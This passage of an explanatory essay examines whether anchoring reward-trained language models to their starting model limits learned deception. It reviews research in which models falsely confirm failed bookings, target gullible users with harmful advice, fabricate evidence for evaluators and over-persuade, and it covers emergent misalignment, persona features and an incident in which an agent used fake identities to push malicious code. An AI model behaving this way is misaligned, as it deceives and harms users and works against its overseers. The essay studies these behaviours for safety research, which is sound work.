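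The broken-commitment figures favour CICERO, but they are rough. When experts checked about 4,800 messages, they found lies in 28. The software caught 20 of these and raised 19 false alarms, so about half of its detections were wrong. It also detects only promises about particular moves, not false offers of alliance, and uses no context from before the previous message. It could therefore miss much of the deception that Park and colleagues describe, which builds up over several messages to different players.

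If CICERO really broke fewer promises than people did, its closeness to human play can't explain the difference, because a perfect imitation of these players would have broken promises as often as they did. The intents are a likelier cause, since they tied CICERO's messages about the current turn to its real plan.

Lies may also have brought CICERO little reward. In another 180 games, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* had copies of CICERO play each other, with three of the seven players able to send messages. Players that could negotiate in ordinary language did not do significantly better than players that sent random messages from old games. The country a copy played affected its results far more. If messages hardly affect who wins, lying can't help much. But all the players were machines, so the result doesn't show how much a well-chosen lie would have helped against a person.

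## Chat models rewarded for approval, sales or votes

The bargaining agents earned points that a program could count, but a chat assistant's reward usually depends on what someone thinks of its answers, and people can like an answer for bad reasons. Three research groups have trained language models on such judgements, or on close substitutes, and measured how often the models misled their audience.

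### Failed bookings and bad advice

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They rewarded it for pleasing its users, as a company might using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in its app. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

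The conversations came from four settings. In the first, the user asks the assistant to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or show, but the booking tool always returns an error that the user can't see. In the second, a therapy setting, users describe a harmful habit and want approval for it. In the third, users wonder whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the fourth, users ask political questions that reveal their own opinions.

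Before training, the model behaved well in nearly every conversation, except some about trying harmful things. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. When a booking failed, the model told the user the booking had succeeded, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

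In the therapy setting, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was considering selling her pharmacy's medicine to buy more. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. It added, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings." On political questions, the model already agreed with users often, and after training it agreed even more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes this pattern to the same exponential reweighting that makes rewarded lies more common.

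Harmful behaviour also increased sharply in three Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, so it wasn't a quirk of one model.

A person might write any of this. A booking clerk who wants a good rating might claim that a reservation had gone through, and a friend who also gambles might excuse the pharmacist's plan. But a therapist would almost never excuse it, and the starting model rarely did. Training made the model produce that reply even though it was improbable under the anchor in that context.

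### How strongly the reference held the model

Williams and colleagues adapted a method from *KTO* (2024), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. In each round they marked the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad. The method uses a reference model, but it doesn't subtract a penalty from the reward. For an answer marked good, training lowers

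loss = 1 − σ( β · ( ln[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] − K ) )

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and K estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference overall. As the answer becomes more probable than it was under the reference, σ flattens out and training pushes the answer up less.

The appendix gives β as 0.1 for most runs, which makes this effect weak. If K is zero, an answer that has become 22,000 times as probable as under the reference model (an increase of 10 nats) still gets 79% of the original push. The push falls below 3% only at about 50 nats. A lie that appears in one in 10,000 of the reference model's conversations becomes certain after an increase of only 9.2 nats, so this anchor could do little to stop it.

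The effect also depends on which model serves as the reference. The published pseudocode starts each round from the previous round's model but doesn't specify a reference model, so the reference may have stayed the original Llama or been updated along with the policy.

Resetting the reference to the latest model each round makes the total drift easy to miss. Suppose the original model tells a lie once in 10,000 conversations and each round of training multiplies the odds of the lie by 2.5. After ten rounds, the model lies in 49% of conversations, and its divergence from the original is 3.8 nats. A developer who compared each model only with the previous round's would never see a divergence of more than about 0.1 nats.

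Renewing the reference can also help, at least by other measures. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated the reference during training with several methods, including a version of KTO. They report less overoptimisation, the loss of quality when a model strays too far from its reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes the success of resets to the penalty, which after each reset keeps the policy near the good answers found in the previous round. If that round had found successful lies, the penalty would keep the policy near them just as effectively.

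Williams and colleagues had first used a simpler method with no reference term. They fine-tuned the model on its best-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new model. The results were similar, but training was slower and less reliable. If this method also kept the best sixteenth of conversations, a model that copied them perfectly could show any behaviour at most 16 times as often as before, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/16. But the limit multiplies with each round. After three rounds it is 4,096 times the original rate, so a lie told once in 1,000 conversations could become the usual answer.

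### Harm aimed at a few users

Few real users would approve of a therapist encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting with a mixed population in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. The notes the model received on each user's character described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else properly. In a forum post of the same title, the researchers add that the share of susceptible users had almost no effect on how much harm these users received. They suggest that the number of such users in the training data matters more than their share.

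The formula for the best policy supports the same conclusion, because it applies to each prompt separately. Well-behaved answers to other users don't reduce the reward for harming a susceptible one. The change is also hard to see in the average divergence. If making a harmful reply certain adds 9.2 nats of divergence and the model does so with 2% of users, the average over all users rises by only 0.18 nats.

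The model could learn to target susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one version, these users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue. The notes might mention a lucky red armband or a blue stress ball. The model learned to encourage harm among users who liked red, and learned it faster than when the notes described gullible people. No human adviser would choose victims by favorite color, though each reply still read like ordinary bad advice.

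When the opening message did not indicate whether a user was susceptible, the model had to infer this from the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried to limit the model's harmful behaviour by mixing in examples from two public collections of human judgements about safe and helpful answers. This helped only slightly in some settings, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting, the added data improved the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, but the model still gave harmful advice. The tests contained no cues that a user was susceptible, so they were unlikely to trigger the harmful behaviour.

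Filtering the training conversations worked somewhat better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rejected conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. The strictest cut-off was close to the level of harm the model showed in the therapy setting before this training. The model still learned to give extreme advice in that setting, and by the end the filter was rejecting nearly all of its conversations. The researchers think the model extrapolated from mildly harmful replies getting higher rewards than harmless ones. If so, training on examples close to the anchor's usual behaviour can still lead a model far away from it.

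In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model began talking users out of their bookings instead. The filter often failed to classify this as harmful, even though its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deceptive.

The researchers also asked a model from the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. When an exhausted restaurant owner was three days off methamphetamine, it wrote that a small dose would protect his job and that agreeing with him would "keep him coming back to therapy". People make similar excuses. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, so it can't establish that the model set out to manipulate the restaurant owner.

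Language models produced the ratings in all these experiments. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the settings are unrealistic, since real booking tools don't fail every time. They say they wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge, not how common it would be.

### Convincing real evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), real people judged models' answers on two tasks. The first was to answer a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The starting model was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate. Someone in a debate usually has to defend the wrong answer, so this anchor may already have learned to do that. The second task was programming, and its starting model was Deepseek-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on correct programs.

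The researchers trained both models with PPO, a standard algorithm for training by reward. They followed common practice, which usually includes a KL penalty, but the main text doesn't state the strength of one. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of arguments about these passages and one that imitated users' general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because the people in their pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

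They then hired 35 people to judge the answers to questions and 10 students to judge the programs, and paid them more for correct judgements. Training raised approval in every case but hardly improved correctness.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
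| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the second reward, evaluators did worse than chance, even though they put in no less effort than before. They used the full three minutes on each question before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

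Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence. The original's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model argued consistently and made up more convincing evidence. When it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals, it produced a long quotation full of figures on the economic benefits, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

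The anchor clearly already contained this exploit, since the starting model fabricated evidence before any training by reward. Training then made the fabrications more persuasive. People do the same thing, for example when a student pads an essay with a made-up statistic.

The programs are harder to classify. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, versus 58.3% for the original model's program. The trained model's incorrect programs also had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, which made them harder to check by reading. The reward was based only on two tests, not on readability, so the tangled style was probably a by-product. The programs look more like work done to pass a test than an attempt to fool a reader.

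Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. So the flawed reward caused most of the damage, rather than reward training in general. The time limit must also have contributed, because few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, let alone check an argument against them. Evaluators with an hour might have caught many of the false quotations.

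### Sales pitches, campaign statements and news posts

In the third experiment, described in *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compete for an audience by writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version the majority preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

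The researchers used no KL penalty, but they trained only a small set of added weights, in a single pass through 1,024 products, politicians or articles per task. Choosing each winning message from only two versions also limited how much the model could change. A model that copied the winning messages perfectly would diverge from the starting model by at most ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats, and no kind of message could become more than twice as common.

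GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, politicians and articles for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found them.

| Harmful content | Qwen: before | Winners only | Winners and comments | Llama: before | Winners only | Winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
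| Election disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| False claims in news posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Many of the changes were small in absolute terms. With the first method, Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose by more than half, but only from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. False claims in Llama's news posts became less common.

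The rate of false claims in Qwen's news posts more than doubled, a larger increase than perfectly copying the winning posts could have produced. Training may have strengthened the tendency to make false claims beyond its level in those posts. But only about 17 posts contained false claims before training, so chance could also explain part of the excess.

The link between deception and success is also uneven. Qwen's pitches misrepresented products more often but won almost no additional sales. Llama's pitches gained about 6 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons, while misrepresentation rose only slightly. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained on winners only and the rise from Llama trained on comments as well.

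El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. Populist rhetoric and misrepresented products increased again. On average, election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The gains in persuasion also held with real people in the one case they tested. Raters preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained on comments to those of the original in 520 of 925 comparisons.

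The false statements are familiar from human writing. One pitch made an ordinary advertising claim, that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing gave the number of dead as 80, where the article reported at least 78. A careless reporter could have rounded the number the same way. By a strict definition the error may not be deception, since adding two deaths is unlikely to attract more readers.

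### Changing the anchor's strength

None of the three experiments compared anchors of different strengths, so we can't use them to estimate how many lies an anchor prevents. They do show that models can learn human-style exploits from ordinary starting points. El and Zou's models did so after very little training, and they kept writing fluently without any penalty.

Comparing β between studies doesn't fill the gap. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calculates the β that makes 90% of a model's answers valid. If 10% of the starting model's answers are valid, the required β is 0.23, and if half are, it is 0.45. If 90% are already valid, β is infinite, because the model shouldn't change. Similarly, the rate of lies under a given β depends on how often the anchor lies.

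Some researchers have varied the penalty within one experiment, though mostly without counting lies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied it for a one-billion-weight model that summarised Reddit posts. A stronger penalty kept the policy closer to the reference but limited how much it explored. The paper argues that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction.

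*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) tried penalties with weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. The two weaker penalties gave essentially the same results as no penalty. With the strongest, making bad outputs rarer reduced the reward left after the penalty. This is to be expected when the starting model itself produces some bad outputs, because removing them moves the trained model away from it. El and Zou cite a 2025 study by Kaczér and colleagues on models that become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning, in which a KL penalty reduced the harm but also made the models perform worse.

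The training with an automatic lie detector comes closest to the missing comparison, since deception fell towards zero as β rose, but its anchor seldom deceived. A fuller test would train copies of one model on the same exploitable reward with several values of β, including zero, then repeat the series from an anchor that deceives more often.

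## Whether human-style exploits are less dangerous

Someone who accepts that training for good ratings can teach a model to lie may still defend the anchor if it blocks strange exploits and leaves only familiar ones. People have always used false confirmations, flattery and invented evidence, the exploits seen in those experiments, on one another. They have had a long time to learn to deal with these, but they have no practice with an exploit that no human would think of.

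How reassuring this is depends on how well people resist deceit by other people, and on whether a model that learned to deceive from people can become better at it than they are.

### How people guard against deceit

Speakers can often gain by misleading their listeners, so believing everything would be a bad policy. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people therefore have mental abilities for avoiding misinformation. People use some of these to judge whether the speaker knows the subject and means well. They use others to judge whether the message fits what they already believe and whether the argument for it is sound. Sperber and his colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but also watch where everyone is going.

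These abilities appear early. Three-year-olds prefer informants who are well-meaning and have been right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) reviewed the experimental evidence on adults and concluded that they also check messages for plausibility and adjust their trust to the source.

Institutions add to these defences. Courts question witnesses, scientists review each other's claims, and professions certify their members. Most of these checks should work as well against a machine's lies as against a person's, since a court can expose a forged contract without knowing who or what forged it. Developers can also write a rule against a particular trick, but only if someone has thought of the trick. For example, they can forbid an assistant to confirm a booking unless the booking tool has returned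 a confirmation, and have software check every conversation for violations.

However, a familiar trick such as a lie can be hard to notice, because it works by fooling the reader. A meaningless string is about as alien as an exploit can be, but it fools only the scoring program, and anyone who reads it can see that something is wrong. The alien exploits that would be hard to notice are strange plans written in ordinary sentences, such as closing the account of every customer who complains, and the penalty for those is small. So the anchor is most effective against the exploits that overseers would find most easily without it.

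Sperber and colleagues also think that most communication is honest partly because lying benefits speakers less often when listeners are vigilant. If they are right, lies are rare in human text partly because its writers expected scrutiny. A model trained on that text faces much less scrutiny than the writers did if its reward comes from a rater who has three minutes to check a long answer.

They are less confident about information that spreads through a whole population. In conversation, people may notice that two witnesses are repeating the same rumour, but they seldom notice when thousands of people got a belief from a single source. A widely used model could be such a source, and users who had each heard the same false claim from it might seem to confirm one another.

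Vigilance against false statements also does little against manipulation that doesn't use them. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, a review of Mercier's later book, accepts that responding to small social cues can be sensible but points out that it gives others opportunities to manipulate people.

### Telling lies from truths

People are bad at detecting lies when they have only the speaker to go on. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time without special training or aids. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

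At these rates, few suspicions are correct when lies are rare. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 statements are lies. The judges would correctly suspect 47 of them but also suspect 3,861 true statements, so only about 1.2% of their suspicions would be right. Such studies usually present equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes the same data to examine the effects of this practice.

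The signs that people look for are also missing from a chatbot's text. People everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous (Levine, 2018), but a model does neither. The meta-analyses in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent, but language models usually write fluently whether or not their claims are true. In another analysis by Bond and DePaulo, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, people believed liars who seemed credible more often than truthful people who did not. Training a model on people's approval is likely to make it seem more credible.

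These findings don't refute Mercier. According to the New York Journal of Books review of his later book, *Not Born Yesterday*, he agrees that no behaviour reliably gives liars away. He recommends asking instead about the speaker's record, how the speaker knows what they claim, and whether their interests match the listener's. Most lie-detection experiments give judges little chance to do this. Outside the laboratory, someone buying a used car, for example, can have a mechanic inspect it.

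A chatbot's user can ask some of the same questions, but the answers may mislead him. Sperber and colleagues observe that people often rely on a general impression of someone's trustworthiness, because judging it separately for each topic takes effort. An assistant's record of answering a hundred chemistry questions correctly is weak evidence about what it will claim when a shop has instructed it to sell phones.

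### Training a model to persuade

A model that learned deceit only by imitating people might be no better at it than they are. Researchers haven't tested this directly, but they have tested whether imitation or reward makes models more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 language models.

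Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. They also used software to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

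The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training on a small and a large version of Llama 3.1. In the first, the models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points but had no reliable effect on persuasion. For the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

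The imitation result gives some support to the idea that copying can't make a persuader better than its examples, although the examples here were conversations by other models, not by skilled people. The reward model result shows that a model can improve while moving only slightly away from the anchor. Selecting from 12 candidates adds at most 1.6 nats of divergence per reply and makes no kind of reply more than 12 times as common.

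Among models from commercial developers, selection by the reward model had no measurable effect on persuasion in one experiment and raised it by 0.8 points in another. The developers' own training mattered more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, and 12.5 percentage points fewer of its claims were accurate. OpenAI hadn't published what it changed, so the cause is unknown.

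The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate, down from 78%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, and found that 29.7% of its claims were inaccurate. In the average condition, the effect was 9.4 points and 16% of claims were inaccurate.

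But the false claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told the large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Across all conditions, false claims didn't add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. By the strict definition, a falsehood that gains nothing isn't deception. But it still misinforms the listener, and rewarding persuasion doesn't discourage such claims.

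The experiments are somewhat reassuring about personalized messages. The researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age, gender and party. This raised persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. However, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, though a conversation also has room for more claims. The findings on political opinions may not apply to other settings. In the therapy experiment with simulated users, a model learned to give harmful encouragement mainly to the users who would reward it.

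### Models against expert persuaders

A second team led by the same researcher tested whether models persuade better than people do, which the evidence above does not show. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, the persuaders argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and the researchers compared the listeners' change in opinion with that of people who chatted with a model about something non-political.

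The study was designed to help the human experts do their best. One group was chosen through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who picked the policy positions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The third consisted of professional canvassers from a fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each group won prizes of up to £1,000. The AI side used standard models from several companies, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, with instructions to argue from information.

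| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

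The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their 1-point gain in persuasion could have been due to chance. The AI led by 6.0 points in the experiment with uncoached debaters and by 4.1 points in the experiment with coached debaters.

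When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the coached debaters' message length and speed, it was exactly as persuasive as they were. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. With the limits, the number of checkable claims in the AI's conversations also fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion.

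So the models' individual messages were about as good as a champion debater's, and their advantage came from how much they could write. A limit on how far a model's wording may depart from human text does not prevent this, because each sentence can be ordinary. The researchers also gave the models only instructions and no persuasion training, so the models that outperformed the experts had not diverged from the versions their developers released.

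Being more persuasive doesn't mean being better at deceiving, and a well-supported argument for a policy is neither deception nor manipulation. But the listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A model with a reason to mislead these listeners would have met little resistance.

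The researchers removed one of the listeners' usual defences, knowledge of the source, by not telling them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. This may not have mattered much, because earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. The study also involved only strangers exchanging text, and a friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than the debaters were.

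In the last experiment, 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' company had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the model increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first. This fits a claim in the Social Science Research Council's description of Mercier's later book that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail. But a lie often has to work only once, since a customer who believes a false claim about a phone for just ten minutes may buy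 it in that time.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, while AISI was testing models' hacking abilities, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

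This was a human-style exploit, since pretending to be several people is an old trick. The human maintainer stopped it by rejecting the bad code, which didn't require understanding AI. False identities can make a proposal look popular, but they don't change what the code does. AISI credits human review and ordinary good security practice with preventing the worst outcomes.

But AISI also writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because only people's alertness stood in the way. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Its overseers had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and they could recognise the familiar trick only after a general security alarm led them to review what the agent had done. The false identities also exploited the weakness that Sperber and colleagues describe, since several agreeing voices seem like independent witnesses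 even when they all come from one source.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. It found actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed the people were real. It is also unclear where the agent's behaviour came from. Human text contains many accounts of false identities, but AISI doesn't report how closely training kept Mythos 5 to an anchor.

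One refusal is also weak evidence about what would happen over many attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maintainers catch 95% of such attempts and an agent tries 50 projects. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. A human fraudster who tried 50 projects would have the same odds, but he would have to write every message himself. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a maintainer who exposed the trick could warn the others. False identities are easy to describe in a warning, though it would have to reach the other maintainers before the agent did.

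## Characters learned from text, and the effect of changing the text

The formula for the best policy treats each prompt separately, which implies that rewarding a model for lying about a phone's battery would not change how it answers a medical question. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training in one setting can change its behaviour in others. One explanation is that models learn kinds of speakers from text, and that rewarding a lie changes which kind of speaker a model plays.

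### A lie as evidence about the speaker

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how this could work. By the end of pretraining, a model can write the lines of many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems from science fiction. Later training develops one of these characters, the assistant that talks to users.

For each training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt. They predict that training on the example makes the assistant more like that character. On this view, a rewarded lie is evidence that the assistant is a character who lies.

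Suppose that in some situation 2% of speakers are deceivers, who lie half the time, and that everyone else lies 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a speaker who has just lied is a deceiver is

P(deceiver | lie) = (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.5

One lie therefore raises the deceiver's probability from 2% to about 50%, and a second lie raises it to 98%. The first lie also raises the chance that the next answer is a lie from 2% to 26%. If deceivers also hide their mistakes or give reckless advice more often than other people, those faults become more likely too, although nobody rewarded them. Deceivers tell the truth half the time, so honest answers are weaker evidence, and it takes about six of them to cancel one lie.

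This model of the process uses invented numbers and applies Bayes' rule to one answer, whereas actual training changes weights in many small steps. Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of the idea, in which training only revises the odds on who is speaking, and find it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

If the account is roughly right, repeated lying incurs a smaller KL penalty than it would if each lie were independent. Ten lies in a row would incur a penalty of 39 nats if each had an independent probability of 2%, but only about 11 nats when the first lies make later ones likely. A policy that plays the deceiver throughout, lying half the time, never diverges from the anchor by more than ln(50), or 3.9 nats, however long the conversation lasts.

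The account also affects how developers might train an assistant. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep its instructions confidential. Marks and colleagues expect that training the assistant to deny having instructions would produce a character more willing to lie in general, so they would instead train it to say that it can't reveal them.

### Insecure code and broad harm

Betley and colleagues published the best-known test in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how they fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions the researchers had selected, and in 6% on 48 they had registered in advance. Researchers call this spread from a narrow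 fault to broadly harmful behavior *emergent misalignment*.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same code presented as material for a security course. This model learned to write nearly identical programs but showed little of the broad misalignment. One explanation follows from Bayes' rule. An honest teacher is as likely as a malicious one to supply flawed code when asked for it, so the code doesn't change the odds that the speaker is malicious.

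Developers can use this effect deliberately by rewriting training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare this method, called *inoculation prompting*, to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully. On their account, rewarding a bluff that the user asked for in a game should do less damage than rewarding a lie that nobody asked for.

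### Looking for the character inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the character in the model's internal activity. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Each field's wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

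The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. From 2.1 million features they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after the harmful training, and strengthened each one to see what it did. The ten that affected misalignment most included several tied to sarcasm. The one with the largest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

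Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for insecure code or for wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned in many of these cases. A score gives a model far less information than a full example answer does, so they concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the trained models' reasoning included references to a "bad boy persona".

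Versions of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than safety-trained versions under the same kind of reward, whereas safety training had made no real difference when GPT-4o learned from example answers. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own outputs. This supports the anchor's defenders, since it means a better starting model can limit how far a fault spreads.

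Rewarding wrong answers on purpose is artificial, so Wang and colleagues also trained a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived people more often and did more to undermine oversight. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2025, reported a broader effect from training that rewards this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, cite this study as a demonstration that emergent misalignment can arise in realistic training. In both studies, rewarding cheating led to other faults that nobody had rewarded directly.

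### From web pages to the assistant

If these features come from pretraining, some of the pretraining text should resemble them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated 23 features linked to misalignment in four open models. They found fan pages about fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic political opinion. They used an open collection of pages because the models' own training data isn't public.

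The researchers then tried to reproduce the effect by fine-tuning models on the human-written pages themselves. This did not reliably make the models misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. But fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same pages raised misalignment to as much as 10.4%, with far less incoherence. The model that reached 10.4% had a rate of 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random pages instead.

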